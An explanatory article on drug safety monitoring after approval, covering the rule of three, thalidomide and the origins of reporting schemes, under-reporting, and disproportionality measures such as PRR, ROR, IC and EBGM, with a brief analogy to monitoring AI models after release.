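# Drug safety signals and the delay before withdrawal

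## Why some harms appear only after a drug is approved

Before a company may sell a new medicine, it has to satisfy a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency (EMA), that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its known harms. Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, in which researchers give the drug to volunteers and usually compare them with people who take a placebo (a dummy treatment) or an older drug. Trials reveal common harms well but are much worse at revealing rare harms, harms that take years to develop, and harms to kinds of patient the researchers did not enrol. Regulators therefore keep monitoring a drug for as long as it is on sale, a practice called pharmacovigilance. They may add a warning or end sales because of what they learn, but these decisions have often come years after the first suspicion of harm.

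AI models pose a similar problem, because a developer's tests cover far fewer people and situations than later use will. Some people propose monitoring models after release and restricting them if harm appears. Drug regulators have decades of experience with this kind of monitoring, including its delays and false alarms.

### How few people take a drug before approval

Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, reviewed the public assessment reports on 498 new medicines that the EU approved centrally between 2011 and 2023. The median number of people, including healthy volunteers, who had taken at least one dose before approval was 1,787 for ordinary drugs and 333 for drugs against rare diseases. These figures have not changed much. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval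 of New Medicines*, found medians of 1,708 and 438 for drugs approved from 2000 to 2010, and they cite a British count from the late 1980s with a median of 1,480. But the yearly median for all drugs together has fallen from about 1,900 in 2011 to mostly under 900 since 2017, which Bouwman and colleagues attribute to the growing share of drugs for rare diseases and narrow groups of patients.

Trials are small because companies size them to show that a drug works, which usually takes far fewer patients than finding a rare harm. Regulators accept this limit. For drugs taken long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening, the international standard is still FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). It recommends about 1,500 people in total, with 300 to 600 taking the drug for six months and 100 for a year. It does not require developers to characterise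 harms that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

### The rule of three

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 1,000, and 3,000 people take it in trials. Each person has a 99.9% chance of avoiding liver failure, so the chance that the trials show no cases is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%.

Statisticians use the same calculation in reverse. If the true risk is *p* and *n* patients take the drug, the chance of seeing no case is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives very nearly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This result is called the rule of three. If there are no cases among *n* patients, one can be 95% confident that the true risk is at most 3/*n*. With 3,000 patients the upper limit is 1 in 1,000, and a risk that high would mean 1,000 cases if a million people then took the drug. The rule gives only an upper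 limit, so the true risk may be far lower, or zero.

If a harm doesn't appear in any of the 1,787 people studied before approval of the median ordinary drug in the EU, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1 in 600. For the median rare-disease drug, the limit is about 1 in 110. Greater certainty, or ruling out rarer harms, requires many more patients. *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards* gives a figure of 3,000 to 5,000 people without a single event to rule out a 1-in-1,000 harm with 95% to 99% confidence, and ten times as many for a 1-in-10,000 harm.

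Even this calculation overstates how well trials detect harms. Onakpoya (2017) points out in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* that it assumes the harm does not normally occur without the drug. That is roughly true of some rare skin and blood disorders but not of heart attacks, and a trial doctor who sees one in a 65-year-old has no particular reason to blame the drug. The rule also assumes that someone looked for the harm and recorded it. Yet trial investigators do not always report events that affect fewer than 2% of patients, or in some cases fewer than 5%, even when they have collected them. A report of "no serious adverse effects" therefore means little until readers know how hard the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking all three.

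### Short trials and selected patients

A short study can miss harms that take months or years to appear. The EU approved Picato, a gel for a skin condition called actinic keratosis, in 2012 based on data from 1,165 patients, none of whom had used it for more than three days. Its users later turned out to have a higher incidence of skin cancer, and it left the market in 2020. Enrolling more patients on the same schedule would not have helped much, because the trial would still have ended before a slow-developing cancer could appear.

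The 1995 standard is based on the observation that most adverse reactions first occur within a few months of starting treatment. Because its drafters knew that some appear later, they also asked for 100 patients to be treated for a year. If none of the 100 has a serious event, the yearly risk could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. Duijnhoven and colleagues consider this requirement far too weak for drugs that people take for life, and propose 1,000 to 1,500 long-term patients instead.

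Bouwman and colleagues report that the share of long-term drugs falling short of the standard has risen from 20% to 46%, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because the studies treated missing data differently. Of the 71 drugs that Bouwman and colleagues count as falling short on six-month use, 57 lacked usable figures. Duijnhoven and colleagues had assumed that drugs with missing figures met the standard.

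Researchers also tend to choose trial patients with one disease and few complications, because they want a clear answer about whether the drug works. The very old, people with several illnesses and people on many other medicines are often not studied until later. Once a drug is on sale, doctors prescribe it to all of these groups, and the FDA (2024), in guidance for its own staff on monitoring marketed products, lists this as one source of new safety information. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule of three applies to each group separately. If a trial of 3,000 people includes only 150 who are over 80, and none of them suffers a given harm, the ceiling for that age group is 2%, twenty times the ceiling for the whole trial.

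Regulators sometimes demand larger and longer trials. The 1995 standard calls for more data where the benefit is small or where healthy people will take the drug, and vaccines in the EU count had been given to a median of 9,772 people before approval. For most drugs, though, trials large enough to settle long-term safety would be expensive and would delay patients' access to a useful treatment. Duijnhoven and colleagues doubt that patients or doctors would accept the wait. Approving a drug therefore means letting the remaining harms emerge in ordinary use, which makes sense only if someone is monitoring for them.

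### Events, reactions and signals

Drug safety monitoring distinguishes between adverse events and adverse reactions. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) defines an adverse event as any harm that occurs in a person who takes a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. If a man starts a blood-pressure pill and falls down the stairs, the fall is an adverse event. It is an adverse reaction only if there is reason to suspect the pill, for example because it made him dizzy.

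A spontaneous report is an unsolicited report from a clinician or a member of the public, such as the patient or a relative, to a manufacturer, regulator or other organisation about a suspected adverse reaction. EMA counts every such report as a suspected reaction unless the sender expressly rules out a link to the drug. This threshold is deliberately low, so even a large number of reports is only a record of suspicions.

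A signal is information that suggests a new link between a drug and a harm, or something new about a known link, and is strong enough to justify investigation. It does not establish that the drug caused the harm. EMA defines a "refuted" signal as one where a causal link "cannot be established at that point in time", which does not rule out such a link.

### Relative risk, confidence intervals and meta-analysis

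When a harm also occurs without the drug, investigators have to compare rates. In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 people receive a drug and 1,000 receive a placebo. Twelve people on the drug have heart attacks, compared with six on the placebo. Dividing the drug group's rate (1.2%) by the placebo group's rate (0.6%) gives a relative risk of 2, meaning that heart attacks were twice as common in the drug group.

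But these counts are small, and chance could have produced the gap. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range around the result, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. Here it runs from about 0.75 to 5.3, so the data are consistent with anything from a drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks to one that multiplies them by five. Because the range includes 1, which means no difference, most researchers would say that the trial has not shown a harm, but it has not shown that the drug is safe either.

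Now suppose three more trials of the same size give the same result. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, would include 48 heart attacks against 24. The relative risk is still 2, but the interval narrows to between about 1.2 and 3.3. Because this interval excludes 1, the four trials together provide evidence of harm, although each was inconclusive alone. Onakpoya argues that such pooling could let regulators decide sooner, provided that investigators publish the rare events in their trials.

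A single trial must be very large to detect a moderate increase in a rare harm. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculated that a trial needs 23,511 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a harm that normally strikes 1 person in 1,000, and 117,697 if the harm normally strikes 1 in 5,000. Detecting a tenfold increase in the 1-in-1,000 harm would take 1,059 per group. Typical trial programmes can therefore detect a drug that multiplies the risk of a rare illness, but will usually miss one that moderately raises the risk of a common illness, although the second drug may injure many more people.

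### From report to action

The route to a decision begins with a report, such as when a doctor sees a patient's liver fail a month after starting a new drug and tells the manufacturer or the regulator. One report is seldom conclusive, and even with a hundred, no one can calculate the rate of harm without knowing how many people took the drug. Staff at the agencies and the companies search the accumulating reports and new studies for safety signals.

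If regulators find a safety signal, they assess whether the drug caused the harm. FDA reviewers consider how many well-documented cases there are, whether different kinds of data agree, whether there are precedents, and whether the drug could plausibly produce the harm biologically. If the drug seems responsible, the regulator judges whether its benefits still outweigh its harms for the approved use. A risk that would get a headache pill withdrawn may be acceptable in a drug for advanced cancer. The regulator chooses an action only after making this judgment. EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) divides the process into more steps, which are detection, validation, confirmation, analysis and prioritisation, assessment, and a recommendation.

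Many safety signals lead to no change in the drug's product information. Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues (2018), in *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*, studied 172 signals that EMA's safety committee assessed between 2012 and 2016, excluding those that had moved into another procedure or led to other regulatory action. The committee had the product information changed in 101 cases and closed the other 71 with only routine monitoring. Spontaneous reports were the only evidence for 43% of the changes. Signals supported by at least three kinds of source had roughly eight times the odds of leading to a change, but this estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 1.5 to 40) because only 20 signals had such support.

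The possible actions, as the FDA's guidance and EMA's *Signal management* set them out, run roughly from mild to severe:

- continued or closer monitoring;
- a request or order to the manufacturer for more data or a new study;
- a label change, which may add a side effect, a warning or a contraindication (a group of patients who should not take the drug);
- a public safety notice or a letter to doctors;
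- a restriction, such as a narrower approved use or conditions on who may prescribe the drug;
- suspension of the approval;
- withdrawal from the market.

A regulator can combine these or skip some. In the EU it can also start a referral, a formal review of the drug.

Manufacturers often withdraw a drug themselves, as Merck did with the painkiller Vioxx in 2004. When they do, the public record may contain neither a regulator's order nor the reason for the withdrawal. Bouwman and colleagues followed 498 drugs, of which 42 had left the EU market by October 2025. The companies gave "commercial reasons" for 41 of them, and Picato was the only one with a stated safety reason. Bouwman and colleagues take this as a sign that safety planning has been adequate, but the evidence is too thin to support that conclusion. The reasons came from the companies, falling sales can result from a safety warning,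 and the newest drugs in the count had been on sale for less than two years.

### Two intervals called "delay"

Picato was on sale for about eight years. Such a period includes two intervals with different causes. The first runs from launch to the first report of the harm. Its length depends on how many people take the drug, how rare the harm is, how long it takes to develop, and whether anyone connects it with the drug. If 50,000 people a year take a drug that injures 1 in 10,000, there will be five cases a year, and if doctors report one case in ten, the first report will take about two years to arrive on average. Slow regulators don't cause this delay, because they have nothing to act on until the report arrives.

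The second interval runs from the first report to the action. During this time, people collect more cases, run studies, debate whether the drug caused the harm, and weigh its benefits against that harm. Better reporting shortens the first interval, but it may not shorten the second and can even lengthen it on paper. If a vague early report arrives in year two instead of year four and the drug still leaves the market in year eight, the time from report to action grows from four years to six, though no patient is worse off. Whether a regulator took too long therefore depends heavily on which report is counted as the first, and on how much anyone could have learned from it when it arrived.

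## Thalidomide and the collection of case reports

Before the 1960s, a doctor who suspected that a medicine had injured a patient could write to the manufacturer or a medical journal, but few countries had a public body that collected such reports. Governments began to set up reporting systems after thalidomide, a sedative, damaged children in the womb. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* gives a worldwide total of at least 10,000 children born with malformations, about 5,000 of them in West Germany.

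### The first warnings concerned nerve damage

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in the autumn of 1957 under the name Contergan. People could buy it without a prescription, and the company advertised it as completely harmless. In its animal tests, even enormous doses had not killed mice. *The History of Thalidomide* attributes this to the drug's poor solubility, which meant the animals absorbed little of it, and says the researchers never measured how much reached the blood. Nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before people started taking it.

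From April 1959, doctors and pharmacists told Grünenthal's representatives about patients with cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness. In October the neurologist R. Voss wrote to the company about three patients who had developed nerve damage after a year on thalidomide. Grünenthal replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice". Voss presented the three cases at a congress in Düsseldorf in April 1960, and many other doctors then reported their own.

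The first report in a medical journal was a letter about four patients from Leslie Florence, a doctor in Scotland, published in the *British Medical Journal* on 31 December 1960. According to Med-Chi's *Dr Alexander Leslie Florence*, he had first asked the company, which told him the drug could not possibly have such effects. By the end of May 1961, doctors had linked at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage to long-term use, and Grünenthal had to make the drug prescription-only.

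### Lenz, McBride and the birth defects

In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist named Weidenbach described a baby with phocomelia, a malformation in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing. Weidenbach found no similar case in the German literature or in the records that a Bavarian institution for disabled children had kept since 1913. It took until 1965 to establish that the mother had taken a flu remedy containing thalidomide early in pregnancy.

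By 1961 German paediatricians knew they were facing an epidemic of limb malformations. One of them, Wiedemann, had seen four affected children between 1950 and 1959 and then saw thirteen in ten months, a yearly rate nearly forty times higher. He ruled out infection, radiation, contraceptives and attempted abortion. The drug responsible was hard to identify. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, asked one affected family about the mother's medicines and received a list of ten that did not include Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide. In August 1961 another paediatrician, Weicker, found Contergan in five of twenty case histories but dropped the idea after hearing that Americans used thalidomide widely and had no such births. In fact thalidomide was not on sale in the United States.

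In November Lenz visited two more families and learned that both mothers had taken Contergan. Weicker checked his collection of cases and found 34 mothers who had taken it. Lenz telephoned Grünenthal, explained his concerns in an express letter on 16 November, and spoke at a conference two days later. According to a Sydney University Press account, 41 of the 46 mothers of children with phocomelia in Lenz's own series had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy. Grünenthal withdrew the drug on 27 November.

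William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had made the connection much sooner. He delivered three babies with similar limb malformations between 4 May and 8 June 1961, checked the case notes, and found that thalidomide was the only drug all three mothers had received. On 13 June he persuaded the hospital to stop using it. He also told the Australian representatives of Distillers, the company that sold the drug in Britain and the Commonwealth, and they promised to pass his concern to London. The London office received it on 21 November. British sales ended on 2 December, and McBride's letter to *The Lancet* about thalidomide and birth defects appeared two weeks later.

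The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke wrote in 2003 in the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* that the company took years to give in after the two doctors' warnings. That fits the nerve damage, which Grünenthal had heard about two and a half years before the withdrawal, but not the birth defects, where it acted within two weeks of Lenz's letter. Most of the delay over the birth defects came before anyone suspected the drug, and several more months passed before McBride's suspicion reached someone who could act on it.

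In April 1962 Josef Warkany, a leading expert on birth defects, still doubted Lenz's evidence because some mothers who had taken thalidomide had healthy babies and some mothers of affected babies said they had never taken it. Researchers later explained both observations. The drug causes these defects only if taken during a period of about two weeks in early pregnancy, and some combination remedies contained it without naming it. Lenz and Knapp (1962) reported in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* that the new type of malformation affected 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg while other malformations had not increased, which counts against explaining the cases by a general rise in malformations or better record-keeping. Warkany accepted the link once the epidemic ended after the drug's withdrawal.

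### Kelsey's refusal

In September 1960, a month after joining the FDA, Frances Kelsey received the William S. Merrell Company's application to sell thalidomide in the United States. Merrell expected quick approval. A 1938 law required a company to show that a new drug was safe, but allowed it to start selling the drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Kelsey objected repeatedly because Merrell had submitted testimonials instead of the clinical data she wanted.

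In February 1961 she read Florence's letter. In her reply to Merrell in May, she complained that the company had apparently known of the nerve damage and not disclosed it. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* quotes the reply: "The burden of proof that the drug is safe ... lies with the applicant." The nerve damage led her to ask for evidence that the drug would not harm a fetus. Merrell had none and withdrew the application after the news from Europe.

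Kelsey asked a question that Merrell, the applicant, could not answer, and the law let her delay the drug until it did. She did not predict the birth defects. The delay did not protect everyone, because Merrell had already sent thalidomide to 1,267 American doctors as an "investigational" drug. The FDA later identified 17 affected children in the country, ten of them linked to Merrell's samples.

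### What a reporting system could have caught

A reporting system would probably have exposed the nerve damage from thalidomide much earlier. Doctors had already linked the damage to the drug and were writing to the manufacturer, which told each of them that it knew of no such effect. A public office receiving the same letters from April 1959 could have seen the pattern within months. An earlier switch to prescription-only sale might also have kept some pregnant women from taking the drug, though not all, because doctors prescribed it for morning sickness.

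The birth defects would have been harder to detect from case reports. Doctors send spontaneous reports only when they suspect a drug, and until 1961 almost no one suspected one. The mother had taken the tablets seven or eight months before the birth, sometimes only once or twice, and might not remember them or know what they contained. Weidenbach would have had no suspected drug to report in 1959. A register of malformations, whatever their suspected cause, would have been more useful because it would have revealed the epidemic and prompted someone to ask the mothers about drugs.

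Even if doctors had detected the harm at the first affected birth, many other children would already have been injured. Thalidomide caused the injuries early in pregnancy, so any woman who had taken it in the previous seven or eight months might already have been carrying an injured child. For the same reason, affected births could continue until about July 1962 after a withdrawal in late November 1961.

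The harm from thalidomide was also unusually easy to notice because, as Vandenbroucke points out, it was so striking and so rare. About 4,000 babies a year were born at McBride's hospital. At the 1.5% rate of congenital abnormalities McBride used in his letter, about 60 of them would have had some abnormality, and three more would have attracted no attention. McBride noticed three babies with phocomelia in five weeks because he had never seen a case there before.

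### New laws and national reporting schemes

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating American drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices, but had little support for reform until the press reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* became law that October. A new drug now needed the FDA's explicit approval, so companies could no longer start selling it just because a deadline had passed. According to Clarke's *50 Years*, companies had routinely sent doctors new drugs to "try out" on patients. The law also required companies to prove that a drug worked, but this would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

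The law changed monitoring by requiring manufacturers to keep records of clinical experience with an approved drug and report it as the government prescribed. The reports' stated purpose was to help officials decide whether there were grounds to withdraw approval. One ground was evidence that the drug was unsafe. Another was new evidence that, together with the old, left it "not shown to be safe", so the government did not always have to prove harm. Repeated failure to keep records or file reports was also a ground. The manufacturer could demand a hearing before withdrawal, except where the responsible cabinet secretary found an "imminent hazard" and suspended approval at once.

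In May 1964 Derrick Dunlop, who chaired Britain's new Committee on Safety of Drugs, wrote to every doctor in the country asking for reports of any "untoward condition" that a drug might have caused. He told them to report promptly, without waiting for proof, and promised that the government would never use the reports to discipline doctors or to question the cost of their prescriptions. The reply-paid forms were yellow, so the system became known as the Yellow Card scheme. Doctors sent up to 100 cards a week in the first year.

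Metters and colleagues (2004), in *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme*, counted nearly 500,000 reports over the scheme's first forty years. They list 14 major safety problems that the scheme helped to identify between 1995 and 2003. In four cases, the authorities stopped sales or use of the product. One was the herbal remedy kava-kava, which had damaged people's livers. Another, the antipsychotic sertindole, left the market in 1998 after reports of sudden cardiac deaths and returned in 2002 with stronger warnings. The other ten problems led to warnings, dose changes, monitoring or narrower use.

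With only national schemes, each country still has to discover a harm for itself. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts that in 1961, news that European pharmacies were restricting thalidomide took months to reach the FDA. In 1968 ten countries agreed to pool their reports in a programme run by the World Health Organization (WHO). A centre in Uppsala, Sweden, has run the programme's database since 1978, and well over 100 countries now contribute.

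### How a report travels today

A valid case report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. An age or a set of initials is enough to identify the patient. This low threshold lets doctors report quickly, but a report with only these four things is almost useless for judging whether the drug caused the reaction. If a 58-year-old woman develops jaundice six weeks after starting a new drug, an assessor also wants to know the dose, the dates, her other drugs and illnesses, her test results, and whether the jaundice cleared when she stopped taking the drug.

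The doctor or the patient can send the report to the national regulator or to the manufacturer. Some countries were late to accept reports from patients. Britain's scheme at first accepted reports only from doctors and dentists, later added coroners, pharmacists and nurses, and opened to patients generally after Metters and colleagues recommended it.

In the United States, manufacturers must report adverse events to the FDA, while reporting is voluntary for clinicians and the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. Some EU countries also require doctors to report, but Metters and colleagues concluded from experience abroad that mandatory reporting does not raise reporting rates. The requirement is difficult to enforce because a regulator rarely learns of a reaction that a doctor failed to report.

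A manufacturer's deadline depends on how serious the reaction is. A reaction counts as serious if, for example, it kills the patient, threatens life, leads to a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. In the EU, a company has 15 days to report a serious case and 90 days to report any other. The FDA's 15-day deadline applies to serious reactions that are not on the drug's label. Companies report other cases to the FDA quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that. The deadline runs from the day anyone working for the company learns the four basic facts. Under such a rule, Distillers could not lawfully have left McBride's warning with its Australian representatives for months.

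Staff then code the report. The doctor may have written "yellow eyes" and the patient "my skin changed colour", and a computer search will miss one of them unless both carry the same term. The FDA and most other regulators use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), a standard list with tens of thousands of terms, and an international electronic format that lets agencies exchange reports. Coding involves judgement, so one coder may record jaundice and another liver injury for the same illness, and a search for only one of those terms will undercount the cases.

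The next task is to remove duplicates. If the woman's doctor writes to the regulator, she complains to the manufacturer, and her specialist publishes the case in a journal, one illness produces three reports. If the harm is rare, those three reports could look like a cluster. Patients' names would make duplicates easy to find, but privacy rules exclude them. Since 2000, British reports have instead given details such as initials, age and a reference number that only the sender can interpret. Staff and software compare ages, dates, drugs and reactions, but they miss some duplicates and can mistakenly merge reports about two similar patients.

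### The databases

The German report goes into EudraVigilance, the EU's database. EMA runs the database, which receives well over a million reports a year. A copy then goes to VigiBase, the WHO programme's database in Uppsala, which passed 10 million reports in 2014 and now holds more than 40 million.

In March 2026 the FDA replaced its drug database, FAERS, with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which also displays reports on vaccines, cosmetics and animal products. The agency planned to add reports on medical devices, food and tobacco products by the end of May. According to the FDA, its seven older databases together processed about 6 million reports a year. That figure covers every kind of product the agency regulates, not just drugs, so it cannot be compared directly with the EU's.

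AEMS publishes reports as they arrive, whereas the older systems published them every quarter. Outside researchers can now spot a pattern sooner, but they also see reports that nobody has had much time to examine. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* notes that the FDA has not made clear how it will check the credibility of reports published in real time.

Collecting reports is easier than using them. Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries*, surveyed 50 specialists from 34 countries, and only 26 considered their country's capacity to analyse its own reports adequate. The sample was small and the researchers chose it for expertise, so the proportion is only a rough guide. Interviewees described countries that gather reports but lack procedures for analysing them, and copy safety decisions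 from richer countries. Copying works poorly for malaria drugs and other products that richer countries hardly use.

### How many reactions go unreported

The usual figure for under-reporting comes from a systematic review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006). They collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had counted reactions by another method, such as searching hospital records, and then checked how many had reached a reporting scheme. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, so in the typical study about 6 reactions in 100 were reported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

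Nobody can tell in advance what multiplier would correct for under-reporting of a particular drug's reactions. If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report represents about 17 reactions. At 82% it represents between five and six, and at 98% it represents 50. Fifty reports could therefore mean fewer than 300 reactions or as many as 2,500, and a quarter of the under-reporting estimates would put the number higher still. Under-reporting was somewhat lower in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, with a median of 85%. All the studies predate most online and patient reporting, so the 94% figure may not describe current practice.

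A drug's harm can be detected even when doctors report few of the cases. If doctors had suspected thalidomide and reported 6% of the roughly 5,000 West German cases, an agency would have received about 300 reports of a malformation that most doctors had never seen. Under-reporting is a bigger problem when the harm is already common and the drug increases it only slightly. It also distorts comparisons, because doctors tend to report more about new drugs and about reactions they already know to look for.

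### Publicity and the missing denominator

Reporting rates also change over time, partly because of publicity. In Britain, reports rose in the mid-1970s after the heart drug practolol was withdrawn for damaging patients' eyes and skin, although the regulator had also begun sending doctors a safety bulletin and putting reminders in their prescription pads. Reports rose again in 2000 during a campaign to vaccinate everyone under 18 against meningitis C. Menang and colleagues describe a similar surge in 2021 and 2022 with the COVID-19 vaccines. Both vaccination campaigns greatly increased the number of people vaccinated, and many of them were watching for side effects, so reports would have increased even if the vaccines were no riskier than earlier ones.

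Suppose the users of a drug have 1,000 heart attacks a year, all of which would have happened without it. If doctors report 1% of them, the regulator receives 10 reports. A television programme then blames the drug, and the reporting rate rises to 10% as doctors and patients start to wonder about it. The regulator now receives 100 reports, although the drug caused none of the heart attacks.

But a surge in reports after publicity can also reveal real harm. Voss presented three patients in April 1960, and thirteen months later the count of nerve damage cases had reached 1,300. Part of that increase must have come from doctors who correctly recognised the damage in their own patients only after hearing about it. Assessors cannot distinguish this situation from the false alarm over heart attacks by the number of reports. They have to read the cases, check when the patients fell ill, and find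 out how often the same illness occurs in people who do not take the drug.

Calculating how often a drug causes harm requires a denominator, the number of people exposed, which a collection of case reports does not contain. McBride could write that almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had severe abnormalities because he was counting among his own patients. In August 1961, Weicker lacked this information and mistook the absence of American cases for evidence that the drug was safe, when hardly any Americans had taken it.

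Sales figures can fill part of the gap. An analyst can use the number of packs sold to estimate how many people took the drug, but not their ages or how long they took it. Dividing the number of reports by that estimate gives a reporting rate. This rate may be far below the true rate of harm because so many cases go unreported, or above it if publicity has prompted reports of cases that the drug did not cause. Regulators therefore also screen their databases statistically by comparing the reports for one drug with those for all the others, which does not require knowing how many people took each drug.

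## Finding signals in case reports by statistics

Nobody can read every report in a database that grows by more than a million a year, so regulators and drug companies use statistics to choose which drugs and harms their staff should examine. The standard method, disproportionality analysis, compares the share of one drug's reports that name a particular harm with the same share for all other drugs. If liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about one drug but 0.2% of those about the rest, staff should investigate why. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the 1970s, its first use to 1992 and routine screening to the late 1990s.

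### Why no denominator is needed

Suppose 100,000 people take a drug and doctors send in 1,000 reports about it, 20 of which (2%) name liver failure. If twice as many people had taken it, there would have been about 2,000 reports, 40 of them naming liver failure, and the share would still have been 2%. The share also stays the same if doctors start reporting twice as many reactions of every kind. Analysts can therefore use the share without knowing how many patients took the drug or the general level of reporting.

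They compare the 2% with the harm's share of reports on all other drugs. According to EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), this comparison assumes that those reports cover a wide mix of products, most of which do not cause the harm. The harm's share of those reports should then reflect how often it occurs in patients on any medicine.

The resulting ratio is not a relative risk, because it also depends on what else people report about the drug. If the drug also caused a harmless rash and doctors sent in another 1,000 reports about it, liver failure would fall from 2% to 1% of the drug's reports. The ratio would halve even though the risk to the liver had not changed.

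### The four measures

Analysts sort all the reports into four groups, according to whether they name the drug and whether they name the harm. With 500,000 reports on other drugs, the liver example looks like this:

| | Name the harm | Do not name the harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on the drug | 20 (*a*) | 980 (*b*) | 1,000 |
| Reports on all other drugs | 1,000 (*c*) | 499,000 (*d*) | 500,000 |

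The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides a reaction's share of the reports for one drug, *a*/(*a* + *b*), by its share of the reports for all other drugs, *c*/(*c* + *d*). If these shares are 2% and 0.2%, the PRR is 10. Evans, Waller and Davis developed the measure using Britain's Yellow Card reports in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001).

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, dividing *a*/*b* by *c*/*d*. Here that is 20/980 divided by 1,000/499,000, or about 10.2, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6.5 to 15.9. The PRR and ROR nearly agree when the harm makes up a small part of the reports.

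The information component (IC) compares the observed number of reports with an expected number. In the whole database, 1,020 of 501,000 reports name the harm, so an average drug with 1,000 reports would have about 2.04 that name it. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of (observed + 0.5)/(expected + 0.5). With 20 observed reports, it is the logarithm of 20.5/2.54, or about 3.0. An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, and each additional point doubles the ratio of observed to expected reports, so an IC of 3 means about eight times as many as expected.

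The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) also uses the ratio of observed to expected reports, which is about 9.8 here. A program calculates this ratio for every drug-harm pair in the database and estimates how such ratios are usually distributed. It starts by assuming that distribution for each pair, then updates it with the pair's own reports using Bayes' theorem. This gives a range of plausible ratios, and the EBGM is their geometric mean, an average taken on a logarithmic scale. In the example, the EBGM would be somewhat below 9.8, by an amount that depends on the rest of the database.

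### What shrinkage does to small counts

The IC and the EBGM both pull ratios that rest on few reports towards "no association", which statisticians call shrinkage. If an analyst expects 0.1 reports and finds one, the raw ratio is 10, but a single report could easily be a coincidence. The IC adds a half to both numbers, which lowers the ratio to 1.5/0.6, or 2.5. If the analyst expects 10 reports and finds 100, the raw ratio is again 10, but the adjusted ratio is 9.6.

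Wu, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Post-marketing safety signal profile of mavacamten*, applied all four measures to a drug for a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Dizziness and fluid in the lungs had similar RORs, 2.8 and 2.7. Dizziness had 169 reports and an EBGM of 2.7, while fluid in the lungs had only 14 reports and an EBGM of 1.8.

### The thresholds that trigger a review

Under the criteria of Evans and colleagues, a pair deserves attention if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chance alone would produce a chi-squared value that high less than 5% of the time. Analysts who use the IC usually require the lower end of its 95% interval to be above 0. Those who use the EBGM commonly require the lower limit of its range, known as EB05, to exceed 2.

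EMA bases its routine screening on the ROR. Candore, Monzon and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non-Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance* that the agency calculates it separately for five world regions. EMA flags a drug-harm pair if, in at least one region, the lower end of the confidence interval is above 1 and there are at least five reports. For drugs on the EU's additional monitoring list, three reports are enough. The harm must also be on a list of important medical events, which keeps staff from spending time on minor complaints.

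The choice of threshold matters more than the choice among the four measures, because EMA found that different measures perform about equally well once their thresholds are adjusted. A low threshold gives staff too many false flags to review, while a high one delays or prevents the discovery of real reactions. EMA advises against raising the threshold for the confidence interval above 1, since that could hide harms with a modest relative risk. It prefers to limit false flags by requiring more reports.

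Regulators call a flagged pair a signal only after someone has read the reports and decided that they justify an investigation.

### Why heart attacks are hard to find this way

These tests can miss a harm that is already common. If heart attacks make up 6% of the reports on a painkiller and 5% of the reports on all other drugs, the PRR is 1.2, well below the threshold of 2. With 1,000 reports on the painkiller and 500,000 on the other drugs, the ROR is 1.21 and its confidence interval runs from 0.93 to 1.57, so the pair fails EMA's test too.

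More reports would change the second result but not the first. If the percentages stayed the same, the lower end of the interval would rise above 1 at about 1,840 reports on the painkiller, which a widely used drug may well have. But an excess this small has many possible explanations. People who need painkillers every day are often old, and old people have more heart attacks whatever drugs they take. Doctors are also unlikely to suspect the painkiller, so many of the cases it did cause would go unreported.

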